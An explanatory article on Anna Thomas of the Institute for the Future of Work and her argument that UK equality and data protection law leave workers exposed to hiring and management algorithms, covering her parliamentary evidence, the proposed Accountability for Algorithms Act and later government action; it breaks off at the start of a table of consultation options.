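# Anna Thomas of the Institute for the Future of Work on algorithms in the workplace

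## Who is Anna Thomas, and what is the argument about?

Anna Thomas is a British former barrister who co-founded and directs the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a research charity that studies how new technology changes work. In articles, reports and evidence to Parliament, Thomas has focused on the software that employers use to screen applicants, assign shifts, set targets and decide who keeps a job. The argument is mainly about law. Thomas holds that an employer can comply with Britain's Equality Act and its detailed data protection rules and still not know how a new system will affect the people who work under it.

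### From the Bar to a research institute

Thomas practised employment and equality law at Devereux Chambers in London. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, the public body that enforces the Equality Act, appointed her as one of its counsel, according to *The team*, by the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW). She then initiated and ran the Future of Work Commission in 2016–17, co-chaired by Helen Mountfield KC and the Labour politician Tom Watson, according to the biography published with her 2026 article for the Bar Council, the barristers' professional body. IFOW lists her role there as head of policy. She co-founded IFOW in 2018 and received an MBE in 2024 for research into the future of work.

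Employment barristers usually see a discrimination problem only after someone has lost a job, or failed to get one, and decided to sue. Much of what Thomas has proposed since working as a barrister concerns the months before that.

Thomas was also one of three independent advisers to the *Review into Bias in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an expert body the UK government had set up to advise it on data-driven technology. The other two were Reuben Binns, whose work spans computer science and law, and the barrister Robin Allen QC. According to *An overview of the CDEI's review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020), the review examined four fields: recruitment, financial services, policing and local government.

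Thomas published her response to the review, *Accountability for algorithms* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2020), on 27 November 2020, the day the review came out. She declared her role as an adviser and supported the findings, but wrote that the review "does not go far enough". Its terms of reference centred on the word "bias", which Thomas called contested, and it recommended more guidance where she thought it should have called for new legislation. Her complaint about the word has substance, because a scheduling tool can treat men and women identically and still set both an impossible pace, and a search for bias would not detect the problem.

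Thomas and Abigail Gilbert seem to run the Institute for the Future of Work together, though their titles differ between its web pages. The team page lists Thomas as Founding Director and Gilbert as Co-Executive Director, while the institute's *DSIT Announcement* (2026), a news item from January, lists them as Founding Co-Director and Co-Director.

### The institute and the parliamentary group

Thomas founded the institute with Christopher Pissarides, a Nobel prize-winning economist at the London School of Economics, and Naomi Climer, an engineer and former president of the Institution of Engineering and Technology. Anne-Marie Imafidon, who co-founded a social enterprise that encourages girls into science and technology, chairs the trustees. The charity's formal purposes include public education, the relief of poverty linked to technological change, and advocacy, according to the Charity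 Commission's register entry, *Institute for the Future of Work*. Open Charities' *Institute for the Future of Work*, a copy of the register data, lists eight employees and an income of £977,733 for the year to August 2024, about four times the 2020 figure.

Most of that income comes from grants. The largest known award is £1.8 million from the Nuffield Foundation, according to Research Live's *Nuffield Foundation funds future of work research*. The foundation paid for the Pissarides Review, IFOW's long study of technology, work and wellbeing. IFOW also thanks the Open Society Foundations, the Health Foundation and Trust for London, among others, in *Funding and partnerships*, and states there that funders gain no influence over its activities in return.

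Trust for London's *Institute for the Future of Work* describes a grant of £150,000 for 2022–2025, which paid for work that included advocacy for an Accountability for Algorithms Act, a law IFOW had proposed in 2020. The funder's *What we fund* describes a second grant of the same size, which runs to 2028 and supports IFOW's efforts to influence policy. IFOW proposed the Act two years before the first grant, so there is no reason to think that the money produced the idea. But IFOW campaigns as well as doing research, and in its reports it argues for a position it already holds.

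The same caution applies to IFOW's best-known political endorsement, which comes from the all-party parliamentary group on the future of work. All-party groups are informal gatherings of MPs and peers with a shared interest. They have no power over legislation and, unlike select committees, are not appointed by Parliament to examine policy and question witnesses. The group registered in November 2020 with David Davis, a Conservative MP, and Clive Lewis, a Labour MP, as co-chairs and IFOW as its research partner, according to *IFOW announced as Strategic Research Partner to All Party Parliamentary Group* (2020). Andrew Pakes MP and Lord Knight now co-chair it, and IFOW is its secretariat, according to IFOW's *APPG on the Future of Work*. Thomas mentioned the link to MPs in 2023, and Justin Madders MP put it on the record before questioning her in July 2026.

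The Accountability for Algorithms Act, which this group backed in 2021, was a proposal from its own research partner. So although the endorsement is good evidence that politicians of rival parties found the idea acceptable, it does little to show that anyone outside IFOW had checked the reasoning.

### What Thomas has said, and in whose name

Thomas has given evidence in Parliament at four hearings that matter here:

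- On 15 November 2022 she appeared before a Commons select committee that was studying the labour market, in the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee's *Post-pandemic economic growth* (2022).
- On 10 May 2023 she spoke to the MPs who were examining the government's data protection bill line by line; the transcript is in UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Debate*.
- On 5 July 2023 she was a witness in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights at work* (2023), before MPs and peers together.
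- On 8 July 2026 she returned to the Commons for the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

She also addressed another all-party group, the one on artificial intelligence, in October 2022, according to the Big Innovation Centre's *Precarious Work & The Digital Economy* (2022). Thomas wrote the 2020 response to the bias review, a 2023 Guardian article and the 2026 Bar Council article under her own name.

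The longer reports are joint work, so no sentence in them can be read as Thomas's personal opinion. *Equality through transition*, an IFOW discussion paper by Imafidon, Thomas and two colleagues, proposed a task force on discrimination and a "fairness impact assessment". IFOW's Equality Task Force, chaired by Mountfield, produced *Mind the Gap*, the 2020 report on equality law and algorithms. The Pissarides Review involved a still larger team.

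Thomas's own views are harder to separate from the institute's in the hearings, because she tends to answer as "we". Asked in May 2023 whether the law on automated decisions protected workers well enough, she cited two IFOW reports and one from the all-party group, then gave the institute's position: "we would say no". She sometimes marks an opinion as her own. In July 2023, she told the joint committee that early findings about technology and job quality were consistent, "in my opinion", with an approach based on rights.

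### From the job advertisement to the dismissal

A workplace algorithm here means software that ranks, scores, predicts or decides something about workers or applicants. Some of these programs follow rules that a person wrote, while others use machine learning, finding patterns in past data and applying them to new cases. Algorithmic management is an employer's use of such software for tasks that managers used to do, such as setting targets, allocating shifts, assessing performance or dismissing people.

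In 2022, Thomas described to the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee how employers can use software in hiring. It can write the job description and show the advertisement to the people most likely to respond. It can then screen applicants with games that test their reasoning, behaviour or personality, and finally run background checks that draw on social media.

Employers collect more data on people after hiring them. Thomas told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that they gather it from wearable devices, cameras, heat sensors and facial recognition, then combine and analyse it, often with an algorithm, to make predictions or recommendations. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, an Oxford law professor who gave evidence alongside her, described call-centre software that monitors each call and prompts the worker on screen to slow down or show more empathy. Two months earlier, Thomas had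 told MPs about workers who knew the rate they had to hit to keep their jobs, but not which factors went into it. Time spent with customers often did not count because the system had no way to capture it.

Algorithms can also dismiss workers. Adams-Prassl described American litigation in which a large online retailer was accused of singling out trade unionists for dismissal. The retailer answered that the warehouse manager neither understood nor controlled the automated productivity system that had dismissed them.

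At the 2023 hearing, Thomas linked these uses to a shift away from the assessment of performance and towards "the assessment of who someone is and how they will behave". Workers can dispute a performance review because it concerns things they did. Predictive software instead finds what successful employees had in common and scores applicants by how closely they match, which leaves applicants with no actions of their own to dispute. The software also reproduces the employer's old habits, which are present in the data. Carly Kind, then director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, reminded MPs in 2022 of a recruitment system that Amazon had abandoned. Most of the company's past employees were men, and the system marked down CVs that mentioned, for example, a women's chess club.

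Sian McKinley, a barrister at the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills who has acted for employers and employees, told the joint committee that much workplace monitoring is old and done for good reasons. Her examples included swipe cards and the devices that keep lorry drivers within their legal hours. She asked whether an algorithm that counts trips to the toilet is any different from a manager who watches the factory floor from a platform. Taken alone, it may not be. Thomas agreed with McKinley's evidence but added that monitoring can rarely be considered alone, because the same data may also be used to set a worker's pay, pace or next shift. That seems right, and it is why the argument is about management as well as privacy.

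It is less clear how common the practice is. Laurence Turner of the GMB union told MPs in 2022 that only 4% of members in a survey with about 1,500 responses knew for certain that their employer used algorithmic processes. He conceded that the figure might look improbably low and blamed a lack of consultation. Some of the most alarming examples come from the United States. Adams-Prassl was not aware of any British or European employer that scored workers on their likelihood of joining a union.

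### Two bodies of law

The Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination based on nine "protected characteristics": age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of one of these. Indirect discrimination means applying a seemingly neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage, unless the employer can justify it as a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim.

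An employer's defence can depend on whether a court finds direct or indirect discrimination. Suppose a ride-hailing firm makes drivers confirm their identity with a face scan, and the scan fails more often for drivers with darker skin. Lawyers have usually treated this as indirect discrimination, Adams-Prassl explained, so the firm can argue that passengers' safety justifies the scan. Adams-Prassl and two co-authors argue that some such cases are direct discrimination. If they are right, the firm cannot use the safety defence in those cases, because employers cannot justify direct discrimination, except on grounds of age.

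The Act also has a rule of proof that helps claimants. McKinley told the committee that if a man and a woman look equally qualified on paper and the man gets the job, a tribunal may presume discrimination, and the employer must then show that sex had nothing to do with the decision. An employer that bought the software and cannot explain its scores will struggle to show this, and remains liable even though someone else built the tool. But a rejected applicant must first have some reason to suspect discrimination and bring a claim.

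Data protection law focuses on the use of personal information rather than on unfair treatment. Its main text is the UK GDPR, the version of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation that Britain kept after leaving the EU. It gives rights to the data subject, the identifiable living person the data is about, including the right to ask an organisation for a copy of that data. An employer must also write a data protection impact assessment before processing personal data in a way likely to create a high risk to people's rights, setting out the risks and how it will address them. Thomas told the joint committee that workplace systems often reach that threshold.

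Separate rules cover automated decision-making, which means making decisions about people without meaningful human involvement. In 2023 these rules were in Article 22 of the UK GDPR, and Adams-Prassl thought a fully automated dismissal would probably break them. Parliament has since replaced that article through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

The Equality Act protects groups that share a characteristic, but it mostly depends on an individual suing afterwards. Data law imposes some duties in advance, but it gives its rights to the data subject, the person the data is about. Thomas told MPs in 2022 that "workers are not only data subjects". Some of the future employees whom a system affects are not data subjects at all.

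Thomas makes three claims. First, equality law and data protection law each miss harms that workplace algorithms can do, especially to groups whose individual members cannot see the pattern, and the two should work together. Second, employers should have a legal duty to assess an algorithm's likely effects on equality and the quality of work before they use it, and to keep assessing its effects afterwards. Third, governments should aim for good work as well as more jobs. IFOW defines good work as work with fair pay and conditions that promotes dignity, autonomy and equality.

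## Why does Thomas say that equality law and data law leave workers exposed?

Thomas's first claim rests largely on the work of the Equality Task Force, which the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) set up after news that British employers were using facial analysis software in job interviews. According to IFOW's *Announcing the IFOW Equality Task Force*, its members were to examine how the Equality Act and data protection law apply to common uses of technology at work, and to look for ways to advance equality other than individual rights. The trade union Prospect (2020) took part. In the final report, *Mind the Gap* (2020), published that October, the members concluded that existing law was "insufficient to provide protection and redress" for people whom an algorithm's assumptions put at a disadvantage. Thomas took the argument to Parliament in November 2022 and July 2023.

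### What workers cannot find out

Workers who want to challenge a decision must first know something about how the employer reached it. Thomas told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that they often cannot find out what the system is for, which factors it uses or how its makers settled the trade-offs. A hiring tool that rarely misses a good candidate, for instance, will also let through more weak ones, and someone has to choose the balance. Thomas added that statistical language makes such choices look neutral and hides who made them.

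*An Accountability for Algorithms Act* (2020), the Institute for the Future of Work's summary of the Task Force's work, gives two causes of opacity. Some systems are so complex that even their designers cannot follow them, and some firms keep the details secret for commercial reasons. Requiring firms to disclose those details would address the secrecy but would not make a complex model understandable. That may be why Thomas asks for more than the software's logic. An employer can explain why it bought a system and what it told the system to look for, even if nobody can explain a particular score.

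There is some evidence that workers lack this information. Laurence Turner of the GMB union told the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee that only 28% of members said they clearly understood how their employer used data about them. Some first learned of a metric when a manager produced it at a disciplinary meeting.

Knowledge alone may not lead a worker to bring a claim, because people hesitate to sue an employer they still work for. Sian McKinley, the employment barrister, told the joint committee that most of the cases her firm sees begin after a dismissal. In these cases, a manager has used monitoring data as evidence of misconduct, and the worker objects to how the employer collected it. Such a case tests one use of the data and may leave the rest of the system unexamined.

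### Traits outside the protected list

Algorithms can sort people by traits that the Equality Act does not mention, and Thomas gave the joint committee the examples of postcode and voice. Machine learning will use any trait that helps it predict. In 2022 Thomas told MPs that these traits are "far greater in number and complexity" than the traditional protected characteristics.

If a tool marks down applicants from postcodes where one ethnic group mostly lives, an applicant from that group can complain of indirect discrimination. The Act doesn't help someone marked down for living in a poor district with no particular ethnic make-up. IFOW worries about both cases. *Institute of Work* (2020), the Society for Computers and Law's summary of an IFOW report on hiring, describes groups with shared but unprotected traits whom these systems could, over time, exclude from the labour market. Because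 many firms may buy the same tool, it could shut people out of more jobs than a prejudiced manager at one firm could.

Thomas also thought it likely that systems would act on several characteristics at once. A face-recognition system could work tolerably well for women overall and for black people overall, yet often fail for black women. A claim that compares women with men, or black workers with white ones, might not reveal the problem. The Equality Act contains a section on combined discrimination, but ministers had not brought it into force by 2025, when the UK government accepted that there was a problem and asked about stronger protection of this kind in its *Call for Evidence Equality Law*.

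### Harm to groups and rights for individuals

Thomas argued that because these systems look for what people have in common, the harm often falls on groups, and "it is not enough to rely on an individual after the event". Suppose a tool passes 50 of every 100 men who apply and 41 of every 100 women. A rejected woman knows only that she was unsuccessful. Someone would need the results for all applicants to see that the tool passes women less often.

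Thomas made the same point in May 2023 to the MPs examining the data protection bill (Parallel Parliament, 2023). If only individuals receive information, and not groups or their representatives, they may be unable to detect an effect or respond to it. Thomas mentioned older workers who feel they are being "designed out" of jobs.

Data protection law has a related limit, because its individual rights belong to the data subject. At the same hearing, Jeni Tennison, who runs Connected by Data, a campaign to give communities a say in decisions about data, proposed giving rights over automated decisions to "decision subjects" instead. These are the people a decision affects, whether or not the organisation holds data about them. An employer might study a few workers and use the results to make a decision about hundreds. Thomas's own example was future employees. Someone who joins a warehouse next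 year may have to work at a pace that software calculated from this year's staff, even though they had no rights over the calculation when the employer made it.

Data law also concentrates on privacy, and Thomas told MPs in 2022 that there are limits to how far it can serve other rights. A worker may not mind her employer knowing how many parcels she packed but still object to the target the employer set from that number. Carly Kind, then of the Ada Lovelace Institute, pointed out a gap even within privacy. The law gives special protection to biometric data, such as facial measurements, only when an organisation uses it to identify someone. Recruitment software that studies an applicant's face for signs of trustworthiness does not identify anyone, so it can escape those stricter rules, although Kind doubted that it works.

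### Decisions spread over several organisations

A single hiring system may combine the employer's own software, a vendor's product and information from data brokers, which collect and sell personal data. In its summary of *Mind the Gap*, the Institute for the Future of Work identifies seven critical choices that people make in designing and using such systems, any of which can introduce bias. It concludes that the law does not hold the key people to account when they make those choices.

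The other two witnesses in July 2023 largely agreed. McKinley said that an employer is liable for the results of a product even though it may not know what data the vendor used to train it. She wanted developers to have a duty to provide that information. Jeremias Adams-Prassl said that small firms are in practice at the mercy of their vendors.

### An illustration: the call-centre applicant

In an invented example, a woman applies to a call centre and records answers to a few questions. The employer has bought software that compares applicants with past employees who stayed for at least a year. It lowers her score for her postcode, because people from that area tended to leave early, and for her voice, because it doesn't sound like the voices of those who stayed. She is rejected without being given a reason.

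Under data protection law, she can ask for a copy of her data. If the processing was likely to create a high risk, the employer should have written an impact assessment beforehand. She also has extra protection if no human took a meaningful part in the decision. She might learn that her voice scored 41 out of 100, but she would not normally learn how the others scored, because those scores are their personal data. She cannot tell from her own score whether the tool treats people like her worse.

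She needs that comparison to claim indirect discrimination. She must show that the scoring puts people who share her ethnicity, for example, at a disadvantage, and the evidence is in the employer's or vendor's records. A tribunal can order the employer to disclose them, but only once she has sued. And if she has a regional accent and lives in a poor district, but neither is linked to a protected characteristic, she has no claim under the Equality Act even if she has all the records.

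A worker's equality claim depends on information about everyone else, but data law gives her access only to information about herself, which is a strong reason to connect the two laws.

### How far does existing law reach?

In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics*, ministers said that the Equality Act already covers discrimination that results from "deploying an algorithm". Thomas does not dispute this, but she disagrees with the government about whether people can use the protection.

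McKinley's evidence suggests that some can, because little is needed to make an employer disprove discrimination. She told the joint committee that European case law on matters other than technology indicates that a lack of transparency might be enough to shift the burden of proof. If British tribunals applied this to hiring software, an employer that could not explain its tool would be in a weak position, and Thomas's complaint about opacity would lose much of its force. The call-centre applicant would still need to know something about the person who got the job, and a presumption of race or sex discrimination would not help someone rejected for being poor.

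Adams-Prassl, Aislinn Kelly-Lyth and Reuben Binns would extend the law differently, by treating cases like the ride-hailing driver's face scan as direct discrimination. They argue that a driver who loses work through such a scan loses it because of race, and they reject the usual assumption that an algorithm is a neutral rule. Adams-Prassl told the joint committee that employers should never be able to justify using face recognition that is known to discriminate.

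Thomas agreed with him. The argument seems strongest for face recognition, where the error follows from a physical feature closely tied to race. It is weaker for postcodes, since people of every ethnicity live in most of them, and it does not apply to traits that the Act does not protect.

Thomas also told the committee that "we need more test cases". This is consistent with her argument that the law has gaps, because judges can clarify what counts as direct discrimination but cannot add social class to the statutory list. Turner argued that workers should not have to wait for new claims to update the existing case law on psychometric tests in the civil service and their effect on neurodivergent applicants. Neither McKinley nor Adams-Prassl thought that existing law was enough. McKinley wanted legally binding rules on AI, and Adams-Prassl wanted rules written for employment, including bans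 on predicting who might become pregnant or join a union.

The data regulator's recent work is better evidence against Thomas, because the regulator used data law to look for discrimination without waiting for a rejected applicant to complain. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audited developers and providers of recruitment software and published the results in *AI tools in recruitment* (2024). According to *AI in hiring*, by the law firm Shoosmiths, the ICO found tools that let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others that guessed gender and ethnicity from names.

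But the companies had consented to the audits, so the results don't show what less willing companies are selling. The ICO then gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for a report on automated recruitment, as Carter (2026) explains in *Recruitment Rewired*. Both projects covered hiring but not the targets and shifts that software sets for people already in work, which are a large part of Thomas's concern.

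### Why a bias audit is not enough

The Institute for the Future of Work's *Artificial intelligence in hiring* concluded that the auditing tools vendors sell for finding and correcting bias in employers' software were often inadequate for ensuring compliance. IFOW reviewed a set of these tools for the Task Force in 2020. It compared the statistical definitions of bias and fairness they use with UK equality law, and assessed each tool's strengths and limits.

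DiversityQ's *Rush to adopt new tech could see companies breaking equality law* lists the review's main findings. The tools rarely defined fairness or bias explicitly, and they carried over assumptions from American law. They assessed a system at one point in time without tracking its later effects, and they were not equipped to correct many of the problems they detected. Thomas said companies were too often relying on audits that "simply aren't up to the job". The summaries of the review do not give the number of tools, so it is hard to know how much weight to put on "rarely" and "often".

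Later evidence supports the finding about American assumptions. Cloisters, a London barristers' chambers, notes in *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO’s recent audit outcomes report* that many of the providers the ICO audited measured bias with the "four-fifths rule". This is an American rule of thumb under which a hiring process raises suspicion if one group's success rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's rate. The tool that passed 50% of men and 41% of women would satisfy the rule, because 41 is 82% of 50, yet it would pass 900 fewer women than men if 10,000 of each applied. British law has no such threshold, so a tribunal could still find that the tool put women at a disadvantage.

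A bias audit also needs demographic data, because an auditor who does not know an applicant's race cannot count that person in any racial group's success rate. Missing data is therefore a problem for any law that relies on such audits. New York City has had such a law for automated hiring tools since July 2023, according to Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) in *Auditing the Audits*.

### How Thomas would join the two laws

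Thomas and IFOW would keep the technical audit but make it one part of a wider equality assessment. In the 2020 version, which SCL describes, the employer examines four human decisions: which system to use, which data to train it on, which outcome to predict and which variables to include. In the call-centre example, the employer would have to ask whether it needed postcodes at all, and why it chose a year's service as the sign of a good employee when people may leave sooner because of childcare or a poor bus service. A statistical test of the finished tool might never cover these choices.

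In evidence reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Thomas told the MPs on the data protection bill that the assessment should also cover equality of opportunity, such as an equal chance of promotion, and disparity of outcome. The data protection elements, Thomas said, "remain essential". McKinley noted that the existing data protection impact assessment would often cover the same ground as an AI assessment. That is a fair objection to adding a second assessment, but Thomas proposed replacing the existing assessment with a broader one. A data protection assessment already has to consider risks to people's rights, so a careful employer could include discrimination now. Thomas would have the assessment include it explicitly. When the all-party group took up the idea in 2021, it specified that an equality assessment would always be included, according to SCL's *All Party Parliamentary Group on the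 Future of Work issues report*.

IFOW also proposed duties to act on the results, as part of its Accountability for Algorithms Act. These appear to be modelled on the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. IFOW would place similar duties on private firms that build or use these systems and require them to make "reasonable adjustments", a term used in disability law. When making strategic decisions, firms would also have to consider whether they could reduce socio-economic and "postcode" disadvantage. This part of the plan would cover the applicant from the poor district, though a duty to consider her position would not guarantee her a remedy.

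The Conservative Party's *Public Services Test* already criticises the public sector version as an "onerous and general duty" and links it to court challenges against government decisions. A private employer could make the same complaint with more reason, since it has fewer lawyers than a ministry. IFOW's plan partly addresses this concern by putting duties on developers too. It is less clear how large a difference in outcomes a firm could leave in place and still claim to have complied.

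The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces equality law and the ICO enforces data law, and the Institute for the Future of Work feared that neither would take responsibility for the new duties. Its remaining proposal was a joint forum with the money and powers to investigate together, support test cases, issue shared guidance, demand a firm's full assessment and suspend an algorithm during an investigation. In 2022 Thomas welcomed the Commission's decision to include AI in its strategy, but said that it probably needed more resources and closer links with the other digital regulators. Kind told the same hearing that Britain has more than 100 regulators, some of which overlap while others have large gaps between them, and that workers would be among the first affected by the gaps.

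Both regulators have since contributed to the UK government's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024), which advises employers on how to check hiring tools before and after they buy them. The guidance covers both data protection and discrimination, but it did not give the regulators the joint powers that IFOW had asked for.

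## What should employers have to do before they use an algorithm?

The recruitment guidance that the regulators helped to write in 2024 is voluntary. In November 2020, the Ada Lovelace Institute had published Thomas's response to the government's bias review, in which she argued that voluntary guidance does not work. She welcomed much of the review, especially its shift from remedies that individuals pursue after the harm to "pre-emptive action" by the people who build and choose the systems. She also praised its proposal to give public bodies a legal duty to be open about their algorithms, but the review did not extend that duty to private firms.

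Thomas wrote that voluntary guidance and self-regulation "have not worked", and she expected "even statutory guidance" to fail. Her evidence was IFOW's case studies of people in insecure jobs. These can show that harm continued while guidance existed, but not how employers would respond to firmer guidance.

Thomas gave a further reason for legislation in a longer version, the Institute for the Future of Work's *Reviewing bias is welcome, but stopping the amplification of historic inequalities* (2020). She wrote that poorly designed systems "actively and always compound" the inequalities in their training data. "Always" is too strong, but the argument still holds if software trained on past decisions tends to repeat them. An employer that takes no precautions will then often do harm, and is also the least likely to read guidance.

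### Can a law based on principles do better?

Thomas proposed an Accountability for Algorithms Act that would give ethical principles statutory force and attach duties to them. The proposal seems to contradict her statement that "principles-based approaches do not translate into practical action", but the legal duties were her solution to that problem. A company can ignore its own published commitment to fairness with few consequences, but if the law required it to assess its software and act on the results, a regulator could ask to see the assessment.

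A regulator can easily check whether an assessment exists, but judging whether the firm then did enough is much harder, because terms such as "reasonable adjustments" and "fair outcomes" are broad. A firm could write a competent assessment, change very little and insist that it had acted reasonably. Courts are used to deciding what is reasonable, and their decisions would gradually make the duty clearer. Until then, much would depend on whether the regulator had the staff and the will to challenge weak assessments.

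### The proposed Act

The Institute for the Future of Work wanted the Act to apply to developers, employers and other important firms in the supply chain once a system passed a risk threshold. Employers would have to assess the system, act on the results and disclose a summary of the assessment. They would also have to record and report when they used algorithms to help make decisions about work, for what purpose and with what outcome.

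Trade unions, charities and other groups would have their own right to make employers explain how their use of data affected equality. A union could then ask for the comparison between groups that the rejected call-centre applicant could not get herself. IFOW's joint regulatory forum would enforce the duties.

The all-party group developed the plan after an inquiry that ran from May to July 2021. Its report, the APPG on the Future of Work's *The New Frontier* (2021), covered all significant "algorithmic systems" at work, because the group thought it was not always possible or helpful to separate AI from other software. The assessment would have four parts:

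1. Before buying or using a system, the organisation identifies the people and communities it might affect.
2. It analyses the risks to them and the ways to prevent harm.
3. It changes the design or use of the system in response, and discloses its choices.
4. It repeats the assessment for as long as the system is in use.

The group also wanted some independent evaluation. The statute would set the aim and the basic requirements, and regulators and industry bodies would write the detailed guidance. Because the duty would be in law, firms could no longer treat it as optional.

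Workers would gain rights to a full explanation of a system and to reasonable involvement in its design and use. The group added rights to work flexibly, to disconnect outside working hours and to receive reasonable notice of shifts. Scheduling software makes these additional rights more urgent, but they would apply equally where a manager writes the rota on paper, and including them would give opponents of the Act more to object to.

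Developers feared that full explanations would reveal trade secrets and help workers to "game" the algorithm. The group proposed telling workers a system's purpose, measures and effects, and giving more sensitive details only to regulators. That would protect the code, but a packer who knows that the software counts items could still choose the light ones first. However, a target that packers can meet this way is a poor measure of their work even if they never find out how it operates.

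The group wanted enforcement to go through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, where the data, competition and communications regulators already worked together. It proposed that the equality regulator and a planned employment rights enforcement body join the forum, and that the forum have the power to certify systems, suspend them or impose conditions on their use.

### One target, step by step

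Thomas described the procedure in most detail in May 2023, in evidence to the MPs examining the data protection bill (Hansard, *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (First sitting)*, 2023). She asked for a duty to tell workers in advance what AI their employer is using, how and why. Under her proposal, employers would also consult throughout design, development and deployment, carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, take reasonable steps to reduce harm and continue to monitor the results.

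These duties would always apply when a system affected access to work, termination, pay, or contractual status or terms. In other cases, they would apply if the impact was significant. She argued that work should have its own rules and cited Canada, Japan and California as places already giving it special attention.

The unexplained target rates that Thomas described to the same MPs are a good test of any requirement on employers. The journalist James Bloodworth told the all-party group of a similar experience. Managers said the targets reflected the speed of other staff, but he and his colleagues had no way to check.

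Suppose a warehouse with 100 packers plans to buy software that sets each month's hourly target at the speed the fastest 30 packers reached the month before. Anyone who repeatedly misses the target may be dismissed. Because the system can lead to dismissal, the duties Thomas proposes apply with no need to argue over whether its impact is significant.

The warehouse would first have to tell the packers that it planned to use the software, why it wanted a target and how the software would calculate it. They might learn that the calculation made no allowance for heavy goods.

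Carol Monaghan, a Scottish National Party MP, asked whether people would ignore such notices, as they ignore cookie requests on websites. Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data replied that the bill confined the extra rights to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Thomas then offered her own threshold. It should work reasonably well for packers, who have one employer and a strong interest in the target, but less well for someone who applies for 60 jobs and receives 60 notices. This is one reason to inform unions and other representatives too.

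Consultation would let the packers explain that some benches handle heavier items or are further from the toilets. But the warehouse is buying a finished product, so it cannot consult anyone about the original design. Only the vendor could do that, perhaps with the staff of its first customers. This is a practical reason for IFOW to put duties on developers.

In the assessment, the warehouse would estimate how often older, disabled or pregnant packers were likely to miss the target, and how the pace would affect injuries and breaks. It may already need a data protection impact assessment, since it would be monitoring people continuously. The 2023 bill would have replaced that document with a less prescriptive assessment of high-risk processing, and Thomas wanted MPs to use the bill to require the new version to cover effects on work. The existing assessment remains in place, which strengthens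 Sian McKinley's point about overlap. The simplest answer is to add sections on equality and working conditions to it.

The warehouse would then have to act on what it found, for instance by adjusting the target for weight and excluding time spent on breaks. Thomas suggested firms should at least consider the desirability of reducing inequality when deciding which steps are reasonable. She told MPs that a full private-sector version of the public sector equality duty "may need to be built up over time". This was more cautious than the all-party group's report, which had recommended extending the duty to private firms.

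Monitoring matters here because the target depends on the packers' own behaviour. If some of the slower packers speed up to slightly above the target to be safe, the speed that the fastest 30 reach will rise, and so will next month's target. The pace could increase month after month without any manager deciding to raise it. An assessment made only before the launch could easily miss this.

Small employers would find this harder. Thomas's threshold depends on what a system does to workers and makes no exception for small firms, so a café with eight hourly paid staff would probably have to assess the software that sets their shifts. A vendor with thousands of customers could do most of the technical work once and share it. The café would still have to talk to its staff and look at the results, but that need not take long with so few people.

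### What Parliament and ministers did

The bill on which Thomas gave evidence lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 general election. The Commons had finished with it in November 2023, and it was in committee in the Lords in March 2024, according to Westminster Brief's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*. The Institute for the Future of Work reproduces an amendment to the bill that set out principles for the use of data at work, including a right to a written explanation of certain decisions. The amendment would have required ministers to take these principles into account when making regulations about automated decisions, but it placed no direct duty on employers.

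The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, had by then drafted its own bill, the *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* (2024). Like IFOW's proposal, it covered the chain of firms behind a system and gave regulators principles to apply. The TUC also wrote detailed amendments to the law on dismissal, under which some workers could ask a tribunal for interim relief before it decided their claim. IFOW's plan focuses more on what employers do before anyone has a claim. The two approaches are compatible, though the TUC's may be more useful to a worker who has already lost a job.

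In 2023, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute warned MPs that the government's data bill would turn a ban on automated decisions, with exceptions, into a general permission with safeguards, apart from decisions that used especially sensitive data. The next government took the same approach in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Where a fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the employer must give the worker information about it and let them make representations, ask for human intervention and contest the outcome.

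These safeguards would help a packer whom the software dismissed automatically. They would not apply if a manager genuinely reviewed each dismissal, even though the software had set the pace that led to it. They also do not require the employer to study how the target affects packers as a group.

A proposal much closer to Thomas's reached the House of Lords in June 2025. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, tabled amendments to the Employment Rights Bill that would have made employers carry out a "workplace AI risk and impact assessment". Employers would have had to consult the people likely to be affected and repeat the assessment at least every 12 months, and again after a substantial change or evidence of an unforeseen risk. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Employment Rights Bill Probing Amendments* (2025) contains the text and the debate. Members table probing amendments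 mainly to find out what the government thinks.

The amendments were narrower than Thomas's scheme in two respects. They required an employer to make an assessment only where the risks or impacts might be significant, and they did not list decisions that always required one. They also defined an AI system as one that "infers" how to produce its outputs. The warehouse's target is a simple calculation from last month's speeds, so its owner could have argued that the duty did not apply.

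Baroness Jones, the minister, replied that employers already had obligations under data protection law and that the data bill then before Parliament contained safeguards for automated decisions. Neither point addressed the argument for assessing how software affects working conditions. She also said the government had left AI and monitoring out of the Employment Rights Bill because the technology was new and it wanted to consult properly first. The bill became the Employment Rights Act 2025 without the assessment duty.

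The consultation opened on 8 July 2026 and closed on 30 September. In the UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), ministers set out eight principles for workplace monitoring technology, including transparency, worker engagement, fairness and regular review. They used a broad definition that includes algorithmic management and software without AI, so it would cover the packing target. But the definition refers to information about workers and does not mention job applicants, although access to work comes first on Thomas's list. Ministers asked for views on three options:

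| Option | What it would do | Main weakness that ministers identified |
|---|---|---|
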